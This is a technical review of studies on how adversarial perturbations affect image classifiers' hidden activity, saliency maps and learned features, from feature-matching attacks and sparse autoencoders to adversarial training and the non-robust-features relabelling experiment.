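The aeroplane example is a reason to test hidden differences by intervention. A researcher can run the network on the altered image, overwrite a chosen unit's activity with its value from the clean image, and let the later layers recompute the logits. If $m$ is the margin by which the original label leads the new one, the share of the attack's effect that this removes is

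$$R = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}.$$

A unit that changed greatly but has no influence on the two classes has $R = 0$, while a unit has $R = 1$ if restoring its clean value undoes the whole attack. The reverse test puts the unit's altered value into the computation for the clean image and measures how far the margin falls.

The test is informative only when it restores a small part of a layer. If all later computation passes through a layer, restoring the whole layer always gives $R = 1$, because the rest of the network then receives the same input as it did for the clean image.

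### Features of the wrong animal

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* comes closer to comparing the attack with natural images of the new class. It describes the altered panda's path through the network as a "datapath", the smallest set of neurons and their connections that is enough on its own to preserve the network's prediction. Testing every possible set would be infeasible, so the researchers train another network to find an approximate answer.

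The altered panda's datapath separated from the clean panda's at one layer and merged with that of real monkeys at another. Where the paths separated, the neurons in one feature map failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear, and a later feature map then failed to detect the ear itself. The network also falsely detected a monkey's face.

The merging suggests that the later layers responded to the altered panda much as they respond to a monkey, with activity typical of the new class. This evidence has two weaknesses. First, several neurons can play similar roles, so an image has no unique datapath. To reduce the resulting randomness, the method favours datapaths in which adversarial and normal images share feature maps. This bias towards overlap makes the merging with the monkeys less convincing than the separation from the clean panda. Second, two images can rely on the same neurons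 but activate them to very different degrees.

The study calls the missed ear and the false face the root cause of the error. A datapath preserves the prediction, which is some evidence that its neurons are sufficient for "monkey". Testing whether the missed ear was necessary for the error would require restoring the ear detector's clean activity. If the label stayed "monkey", the missed ear would be a side effect. The study covers only two pairs of classes in depth, panda and monkey, and cannon and racket, so it illustrates what can happen but doesn't establish how often.

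### Attributes predicted from hidden activity

Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, translated a network's hidden activity into attributes that a person can read, such as "blue head". They used three collections of labelled images:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Attributes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 | 85 |
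| Large Attribute Dataset | 78,017 | 230 | 359 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 200 | 312 |

For each image, they took the features $\theta(x)$ computed by a ResNet-152 and learned a matrix $W$ that turns them into attribute scores. The method compares these scores with each class's attribute list $\phi(y)$, which people had compiled, through

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{\top} W \phi(y),$$

and training adjusts $W$ so that the correct class gets the highest value. They attacked the network's standard classifier with an iterated version of FGSM, leaving the attribute predictor out of the attack. The budgets were 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12, or about 3/255, 15/255 and 31/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The larger two are well above the usual limits.

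In one example, the network correctly labelled a painted bunting and predicted attributes including a red belly and a blue head. After the attack changed the label to "herring gull", the network predicted a white belly and a white head. In another, the attack changed the label of a red-winged blackbird to "red faced cormorant", while the score for "orange wing" fell and the score for "red head" rose. The saliency maps for the clean and attacked blackbird images looked quite similar, so the change was visible in the predicted attributes but not in the maps.

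This looks like ordinary processing, because the hidden features moved towards those of the wrong species. But the attribute scores may provide little information beyond the label. The attribute lists describe whole classes, and $W$ is trained to match each image to its class's list, not to detect a white belly in a particular photograph. A high score for "white belly" might mean only that the image resembles a gull in some way. Detectors trained on attribute labels for individual photographs would be more informative, especially if they also worked on white-bellied birds of other species.

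Reducing the hidden activity to attributes also discards information. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-152 has 2,048 values, and 312 attribute scores cannot capture every way those values might change. An altered image of a bunting could have gull-like attribute scores and still produce hidden activity unlike that of any bird image.

On the bird photographs, the attribute-based classifier was clearly more accurate under attack than the standard one. Some images that the standard classifier got wrong must therefore have kept attribute scores that best matched the correct species. For those images, the attack changed the label without moving the hidden features all the way to those of another species. Gulshad and colleagues also marked the predicted attributes with boxes, but a separate object detector drew them, so they do not show which parts of the image the attacked classifier used.

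### Making hidden activity match another image

The previous studies attacked the label and then examined the hidden layers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked a hidden layer directly. They started with a source image $x$ and a guide image $x_g$ of a different class, and searched for an altered source image whose activity at layer $l$ was as close as possible to the guide's:

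$$\min_{x'} \; \|h^l(x') - h^l(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) presents this method as a reworking of Szegedy and colleagues' attack that targets a hidden layer instead of the output. The change to each pixel was usually limited to 10/255. Sabour and colleagues found the distortion negligible at that limit and saw no trace of the guide image in the altered pictures.

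"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" tested 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, each made up of a source and a guide. It altered each source so that the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, responded to it much as it did to the guide. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases gave it the guide's. On other networks, including GoogLeNet and two versions of AlexNet trained partly or wholly on pictures of places, the altered image got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The search for these alterations didn't use the labels, so the labels changed as a result of an intervention on hidden activity. This is expected, because the logits depend only on the last hidden layer and will match the guide's if that layer's response does.

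Sabour and colleagues then measured how close the match was on more than 20,000 pairs. Even with a budget of 5/255, the search reduced the distance between the image's activity in the last hidden layer and the guide's by at least a fifth in 99.9% of pairs. At 10/255, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. Many were closer to the guide than any natural image was.

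They also found the three natural images whose hidden activity was closest to each altered image's, and compared them with the three closest to the guide image. Across six networks, all three matched in 71–91% of cases, and at least two matched in 95–100%.

An image can be near a natural one and still be abnormal if it departs in a direction that natural images never take. Two tests addressed this, both using 15 reference images drawn from the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. The first fitted a flat surface with a bell-curve spread to the reference images, shifted it to pass through the guide, and computed how likely the altered image's activity was under that model. The second measured whether the reference images lay in similar directions when viewed from the altered image and from the guide. If $z$ is the activity being tested, $g$ the guide's activity and $r_1, \dots, r_{15}$ the reference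 images' activity, the score is the average cosine

$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \frac{(r_i - z)\cdot(r_i - g)}{\|r_i - z\|\,\|r_i - g\|},$$

which equals 1 if $z$ behaves exactly like the guide. They scored the guide's remaining close neighbours and some more distant ones in the same way. The altered images fell within the range of natural activity on both tests, at the last hidden layer and at the last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the convolutional layers.

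This is the best evidence so far that an imperceptible perturbation can produce activity typical of the new class in the layer that the attack targets. Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the activity in other layers. Reconstructions from early layers looked more like the source, and those from later layers more like the guide. A natural photograph of the guide's class would presumably resemble that class in the early layers as well. Activity can therefore be normal at each layer but form a sequence that no natural image produces, and testing one layer at a time would miss this.

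The match also depended on the network. On average, 54% of the images made for one network fooled another, but in most cases the second network did not consistently give them the guide's label. If the perturbation had added general features of the guide's class, other networks should have recognised them more often. The results may also not carry over to PGD, because the search optimises for a close match with a natural image, while PGD only increases the loss. Sabour and colleagues describe their images as qualitatively different from those made to change a label.

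### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In a common design, feature $j$ has the activation

$$a_j = \max(0,\ e_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j + c.$$

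Here $e_j$ is the pattern that switches the feature on, $b_j$ sets how strong the pattern must be, $v_j$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, and $c$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. Two teams have applied sparse autoencoders to attacked images while studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

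Stevinson and colleagues examined the image encoder of a CLIP model, a 12-layer vision transformer that reaches about 70% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels. They used publicly available autoencoders that expand the encoder's 768 values per layer into a dictionary of 49,152 features. Some autoencoders had trained on the average activity of the image patches, and others on the summary token, an extra position where the transformer collects information about the whole image. The team generated 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 5/255.

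They first checked that the autoencoders still worked on attacked images. One layer at a time, they replaced the encoder's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and measured accuracy.

| Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, reconstructed | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
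| Attacked, reconstructed | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Random noise, reconstructed | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

Stevinson and colleagues selected image pairs in which the attack had worked, so accuracy without reconstruction is 100% for clean images and 0% for attacked ones. Nearly all the attacks still worked after reconstruction at layers 2, 5 and 8, so the dictionary features capture enough of the perturbation to keep the label wrong. At layer 11, reconstruction corrected 11% of the attacked images but also caused 14% of the clean ones to be misclassified. The team suggests that the autoencoders may filter out some of the adversarial noise.

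This check is an intervention, which makes it stronger than a comparison of activity alone. But it measures only whether the label is correct. If an attack changed the label of a dog image to "hammer" and the reconstruction changed it to "teapot", accuracy would be zero in both cases, even though the autoencoder had lost what made the network choose "hammer". Counting how often the reconstructed image kept the same wrong label would reveal this loss.

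The team then compared clean and attacked images at each layer, with randomly noised images as a control. They measured how many features were active, how strongly, and how many the images shared, counting a feature as active above a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.001. They present the comparisons as plots and call the investigation preliminary. They did not include natural images of the wrong class. Suppose a clean image of a dog and an attacked version classified as a hammer each activate 40 features and share 20. That could indicate abnormal activity, but a photograph of an actual hammer might share only 5 features with the clean dog image.

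### Counts of active features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted active features in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They expected attacks to activate more features. In their account, an attacker can exploit overlaps between features at one layer to disturb other features, and then use the disturbed features to disturb the next layer. The table gives the average number of active features per image, with the ratio to the clean count in brackets. Each average is from 100,000 images.

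| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 (1.28) | 40.4 (1.12) |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 (1.29) | 42.1 (1.28) |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 (1.10) | 75.9 (1.23) |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 (1.03) | 101.5 (1.39) |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 (1.02) | 351.4 (2.79) |

A revision note of 15 September 2025 reports that a bug in the plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images in the original figure. The corrected figure shows the same 2.8-fold increase for PGD at the last stage as the table does. The paper's text states that FGSM's increase stayed near 1.3 through stages 1 to 3, but in these counts it had mostly disappeared by stage 3.

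The PGD count at stage 4 is far outside the normal range. Gorton and Lewis report a standard error of 0.068 for the clean average. If each image contributed one count, this implies a standard deviation of about 21.5 across clean images, so the average PGD image was more than ten standard deviations above the clean average. If the clean images covered all the ImageNet classes, few if any classes could have an average near 351, so activity typical of a new class is unlikely to explain the PGD count. This is stronger evidence of abnormal activity than a difference from the original image would be.

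The result also contrasts with Sabour and colleagues' images, whose activity stayed within the natural range. An imperceptible perturbation can therefore change a label without producing abnormal activity, although PGD may often produce it. FGSM's count at stage 4 was almost the same as for clean images, which also suggests this. However, Gorton and Lewis do not report how often FGSM changed the label, so the strength of this evidence is unclear.

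PGD may produce the extra features only after it has changed the label. It usually takes a fixed number of steps and keeps raising the loss even if the first few were enough to fool the network. The later steps can push the hidden activity far beyond what the new label requires. Stopping the attack as soon as the label changes would separate the activity behind the error from the activity added afterwards. Feature counts for random noise of the same size would also help, particularly in the early layers, where FGSM and PGD both raised the count by up to 29%.

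The autoencoder itself might account for some of the increase. It learned its dictionary from natural images and can only represent other activity with the same features. Suppose a feature has $b_j = -1$ and an image gives it a score $e_j \cdot h$ of 0.6, so the feature stays off. If an attack doubles every value in the layer, the score rises to 1.2 and the feature switches on, which raises the count even though the network has detected nothing new. Activity in a direction that the dictionary lacks can have a similar effect, because the autoencoder may approximate it by combining many weakly active, unrelated features.

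In both cases the activity is unusual, so a high count can still be a sign of abnormality, but it doesn't show that the network detected 351 things in the picture. Rescaling the attacked activity to its usual strength before counting would test the first possibility, and comparing reconstruction errors for clean and attacked images would help test the second. A low error would be inconclusive, because an autoencoder can accurately rebuild unnatural activity from features that no longer mean what they mean in natural images. For example, a feature that responds to feathers in photographs of birds might appear in the description of an attacked panda only because its direction happens to fit the activity.

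## Networks trained to resist perturbations, and their saliency maps

An ordinary network and one trained to resist perturbations produce very different gradient maps. Some researchers take this difference as a sign that ordinary networks rely on the wrong things.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has altered every training image. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

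$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which is the outer minimization. The next step needs new perturbations because the weights have changed. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

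For a small budget, the inner maximum is roughly

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Adversarial training therefore penalises large pixel gradients, which are also what a gradient map displays. We should expect it to change the maps whatever else it does to the network.

### Gradient maps that follow outlines

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The maps looked like noise for the ordinary networks, but for the adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other features a person would notice, even though the maps had only been scaled and clipped.

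Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with much larger perturbation limits than in training, about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 compared with 4/255. The images made for ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those made for resistant networks often looked like members of another class. They conclude that the two kinds of network learn fundamentally different features. They argue that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them should be closer to human vision.

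*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) builds on this idea. It uses adversarially trained networks to define which changes to an image are meaningful, and treats the directions that such training suppresses as brittle. Inferring bad reasoning from the noise in an ordinary network's map requires a further assumption, that a noisy gradient map means the network based its decision on scattered pixels that have little to do with the object.

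### Alignment and distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient map resembles its image. If $z$ is the logit of the predicted class, the alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla z(x)|}{\|\nabla z(x)\|}.$$

For an image of a given length, alignment is greatest when the map has the same pattern as the image or is its exact negative. Alignment was compared with $\rho(x)$, the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest image with a different label.

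The simplest linear classifier labels an image $x$ by whether $w\cdot x$ is positive or negative. The gradient is $w$, and the shortest way to change the label is to move the image along $w$ until $w\cdot x$ reaches zero. The distance moved is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, which is also the alignment.

This makes the noisy maps less surprising. A 224 by 224 colour image whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194. If changing each value by 2/255 flips the label, the boundary is at most 3.0 away. The cosine of the angle between the image and the map is then at most 0.016, so the two are almost perpendicular. For this classifier, the lack of resemblance and the vulnerability are the same property, so the lack of resemblance is not separate evidence of faulty reasoning.

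In a real network the link is looser. Each logit includes a term $\beta$ that comes from the network's constants and not from the image. With many classes, the distance to the boundary also depends on the difference between two logits, whereas the usual map explains only one. Etmann and colleagues prove that

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\|\,\|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

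Here $\tilde\rho$ is the distance estimated from the gradients at $x$. The gradient of the predicted class's logit is $g$, and the gradient of the difference between that logit and the nearest rival class's logit is $g^\dagger$, a contrastive map. Bars mark gradients scaled to length 1, and $\beta^\dagger$ is the difference between the two classes' constant terms. If the last two terms are small, a large distance implies a large alignment. The converse does not hold, so a network whose map resembles the image may still not resist perturbations.

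"On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability" tests whether saliency maps align more closely with the image in networks that are more resistant to perturbations. It compares 16 networks for MNIST and versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, trained with different strengths of a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss. This penalty, used in place of adversarial training, also makes networks more resistant. On ImageNet, the median alignment between saliency map and image rose with the median distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off.

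For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet, so an ImageNet photograph with a well-aligned map was no harder to attack than others on the same network. The signed product of image and scaled gradient had a median near zero, so the map was about as likely to resemble the photograph's negative as the photograph. The median alignment rose because these products spread further from zero in both directions.

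On ImageNet, the ratio of the contrastive map's alignment to its upper bound rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the penalty grew stronger. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes these networks behave more like linear classifiers. If so, part of the improvement in the maps comes from smoother gradients.

### Images with a known informative region

A saliency map can resemble the image without marking the pixels that matter. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative pixels are known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains an uninformative square patch of lines.

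Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost none of their predictions, so both based their decisions on the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted the digit and the patch, whereas the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit. This is direct evidence against inferring distorted reasoning from noisy maps, because the ordinary networks used the right part of the image even though their maps were misleading.

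Shah and colleagues attribute the misleading maps to "feature leakage", in which the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they put the digit at the top of every image. The ordinary networks' maps then highlighted the digit and suppressed the patch.

They also analysed a simpler case in which each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. They proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at all five positions. Ordinary networks trained on these data behaved this way. Networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 highlighted only the position of the nonzero number.

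The equal gradients correctly show what an attacker could exploit. Suppose a classifier adds up the first five numbers of its input, which are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An attack that lowers each by 0.35 changes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the label. The four positions that held zeros account for 1.4 of the 1.75 drop, so resetting them to zero would raise the sum to 0.65 and restore the label.

The wrong label in this example depends on positions that contributed nothing to the right one, as in the relocated-evidence reading. But the classifier computes the same sum throughout, so its processing is ordinary. Attacking BlockMNIST images and then blanking the patch would test whether trained networks behave similarly.

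Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each photograph by gradient size. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below 40, so the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful for classification than the highest-ranked. For resistant networks, the difference was positive and grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

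On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, even the saliency maps of small ordinary networks ranked pixels usefully, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they were often no better than a random ranking. The test measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

### Why resistance changes the gradients

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the clearer maps by treating natural images as a surface, called the data manifold, within the much larger space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it produces an image unlike the training data.

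A two-pixel example shows how this affects a saliency map. Suppose the two pixels are equal in every natural image. The scores $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ then agree on all natural images, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (11, −9). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 does not change the first score but adds 0.2 to the second. A penalty on the gradient's size would favour the first score, which is just as accurate on natural images.

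Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if it is relatively insensitive to moves off the surface. They prove that, for very small random noise, a model has this property exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different methods and strengths of training to resist perturbations. Networks with little or no such training were more sensitive to changes off the surface than along it. Stronger training first reduced sensitivity off the surface, with little effect on sensitivity along it.

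Researchers measured how sensible a saliency map looked by comparing it with the change an image-generating model would make to render the picture more typical of the data. They used another network's activity as a stand-in for human judgements of similarity. Alignment between the two rose with resistance to perturbations, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell as the networks became insensitive to natural variation and lost accuracy.

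Srinivas and colleagues also added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the resistant network. This suggests that resistant training strengthened a distinction the ordinary network had already learned. The researchers acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that resistant training produces off-manifold robustness, and that the image-generating model is only an approximate standard.

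On this account, much of the noise in an ordinary network's map reflects sensitivity to changes that rarely occur among natural images. The noise is therefore poor evidence of how the network classifies a clean photograph, but an attack can exploit the sensitivity behind it. The account is also compatible with the abnormal-activity reading, since training on natural images does little to constrain how the network responds to changes that move an image off the surface.

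Other ways of making a network resistant have similar effects. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found aligned gradients under randomized smoothing, which combines a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have aligned gradients, which made them more resistant to attack.

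The form of the attack also affects the saliency maps. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study a close relative of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, in the limit of many images, many hidden units and a shrinking perturbation budget, this method selects an optimal classifier with a small sum of absolute gradients. Penalising that sum favours maps in which most pixels score near zero.

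Such a penalty can also remove informative pixels. Suppose one pixel always equals the label, 1 or −1, another always equals half of it, and the weighted sum must reproduce the label. The weights (1, 0) have the smallest sum of absolute values, while (0.8, 0.4) have the smallest sum of squares. The first solution has the cleaner map, but it ignores the second pixel, which also predicts the label perfectly.

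A clean map can also be less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added layer that blurs the feature maps. The table gives results for plain gradients. Higher concentration means fewer pixels hold most of the score, and higher instability means the map changes more relative to the change in the logits.

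| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | concentration | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | concentration | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | concentration | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

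Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated on all three datasets, but less stable by this measure. In a user study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. Higher ratings don't necessarily mean better decisions, since blurring lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 70.8% to 66.6% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

### Attention and features in fine-tuned transformers

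The studies above compare gradients, whereas *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a ViT-B/16 before and after further training on altered images. The alterations were Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise at three strengths. Although the paper calls this training adversarial, neither alteration is chosen to fool the network, and the stronger versions are meant to be visible, so the results bear only indirectly on imperceptible attacks.

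Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It hardly affected accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise hardly affected accuracy on blurred ones. The researchers then applied the final classification layer to the activity at earlier layers. Among images that a network classified correctly at some layer, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer after the additional training.

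They then compared the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other patch, for clean and altered images. Their main measure was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j A_j \log A_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the weight on patch $j$. Four equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, and a single weight of 1 gives zero. The difference in entropy between clean and altered images changed sign as the image passed through the layers. For blur it was largest in the original network. For noise the original network stood out mainly in layers 2 to 5.

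The results support a change in attention, but it is unclear whether blur concentrates it or spreads it out, because the paper's interpretations contradict each other. The paper takes a negative difference to mean that attention is more concentrated on the altered image, but later takes a high positive difference to mean the same thing. Attention weights also don't directly measure which patches determine the label.

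Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each network's second-to-last transformer layer and compared the features active in clean and blurred versions of the same patches. The distributions of similarity scores were nearly identical for the original network and the one trained on the strongest blur. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy may not depend on fundamentally different representations.

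The comparison is too indirect to settle this. It measures how much blur changes the features within each network, so two networks with entirely different features could produce the same distribution. Accuracy on blurred images also rose by 10 percentage points while the distribution hardly changed, so the measure did not detect whatever caused the improvement.

### Smoother gradients or different features

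Some of the difference between the maps can arise without the network having learned new features. SmoothGrad usually produces sharper maps than the plain gradient for an ordinary network, without changing its weights.

Resistant training probably changes the features as well. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiment, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%, so the standard and resistant networks disagreed on many natural images. The recognisable objects that Tsipras and colleagues produced with large perturbations are weaker evidence of new features than they appear, because PGD builds these images by following the gradients. They therefore partly repeat the finding that the gradients look sensible.

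A sensible saliency map doesn't show that a resistant network's perception is similar to a human's. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) tested 18 networks with different levels of resistance and found that even highly resistant ones remained far from human perception.

A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows why we can infer little about an ordinary network from a resistant one. One input value matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak values, each with a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time, but an attack that shifts each one by 0.08 away from the label makes the average wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of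 the time with or without the attack.

The averaging classifier's gradient map is spread evenly over 10,000 values, while the resistant classifier's map marks a single value. Both maps are accurate. The averaging classifier does better on clean data, even though it relies on what are called non-robust features, and it gives no weight to the value marked in the resistant classifier's map. Similarly, the outlines in a resistant image network's map could matter much less to an ordinary network.

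## Retraining and human experiments on whether perturbations carry real evidence

A classifier that averages thousands of weakly informative values can be both very accurate and very easy to attack, as in Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical example. If image networks work similarly, an adversarial perturbation may add real evidence for the wrong class, in patterns that people do not use. The network would then be responding correctly to what is in the altered image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples arise this way. To test this, they trained new networks on perturbed images and measured how well those networks classified ordinary ones.

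### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels. With two classes, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

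$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but its worst-case average is negative.

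Suppose furriness has an average of 0.8 in the first formula, and an attack within the budget can lower it by at most 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.7, so it is robust. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3, but an attack within the same budget can lower it by 0.5. Its worst-case average is −0.2, so the texture helps on ordinary images but favours the wrong class under attack.

Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust, so it doesn't favor ears over texture if both predict "cat" equally well. On this account, the attack reverses the non-robust features and the network processes them normally, giving them their usual weight.

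The definition alone cannot show that this happens, so the case for useful non-robust features depends on experiments. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. The two-pixel scores in the previous section are such a pair.

### The relabelling experiment

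Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class on the list, so every bird gets the target "cat".
3. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network predict the target.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
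5. Train a new network on these images, then test it on untouched images with their true labels.

An altered bird still looks like a bird but is labelled "cat" in the new training set, so a person who learned from these images would learn the wrong names for objects. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value on average.

The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, sorts some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on unmodified test images.

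| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so both new networks had learned something true about natural images. Ilyas and colleagues also tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same classes. The network trained with random relabelling scored 55%, and the one trained with fixed relabelling scored 44%.

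The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the dataset. If the test images are in the same proportions, answering "dog" every time would score 58%.

### Why fixed relabelling is the stricter test

With random relabelling, a network might still learn from visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how this could happen in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to comments on the original paper. In their example, a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1 towards the target.

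Random relabelling gives the label "cat" to as many dogs as cats, so before the attack the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack raises it slightly in images labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in images labelled "dog". A new network could pick up this correlation and use the feature to classify clean images correctly. Gabriel Goh, one of the commentators, found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy.

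With fixed relabelling, every dog image is labelled "cat" and every cat image "dog". Images labelled "cat" have a feature value of about −0.9, and those labelled "dog" about 0.9. A network that learns from this feature will get every clean image wrong. Any success on clean images must come from something the attack can fully reverse.

On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the true label to 43.7% of clean test images and the next class on the list to only 16.2%. A network that had learned only from the visible objects in the training set would have chosen the next class, calling a bird a "cat", and scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing. The new network had learned more from the perturbations than from the objects.

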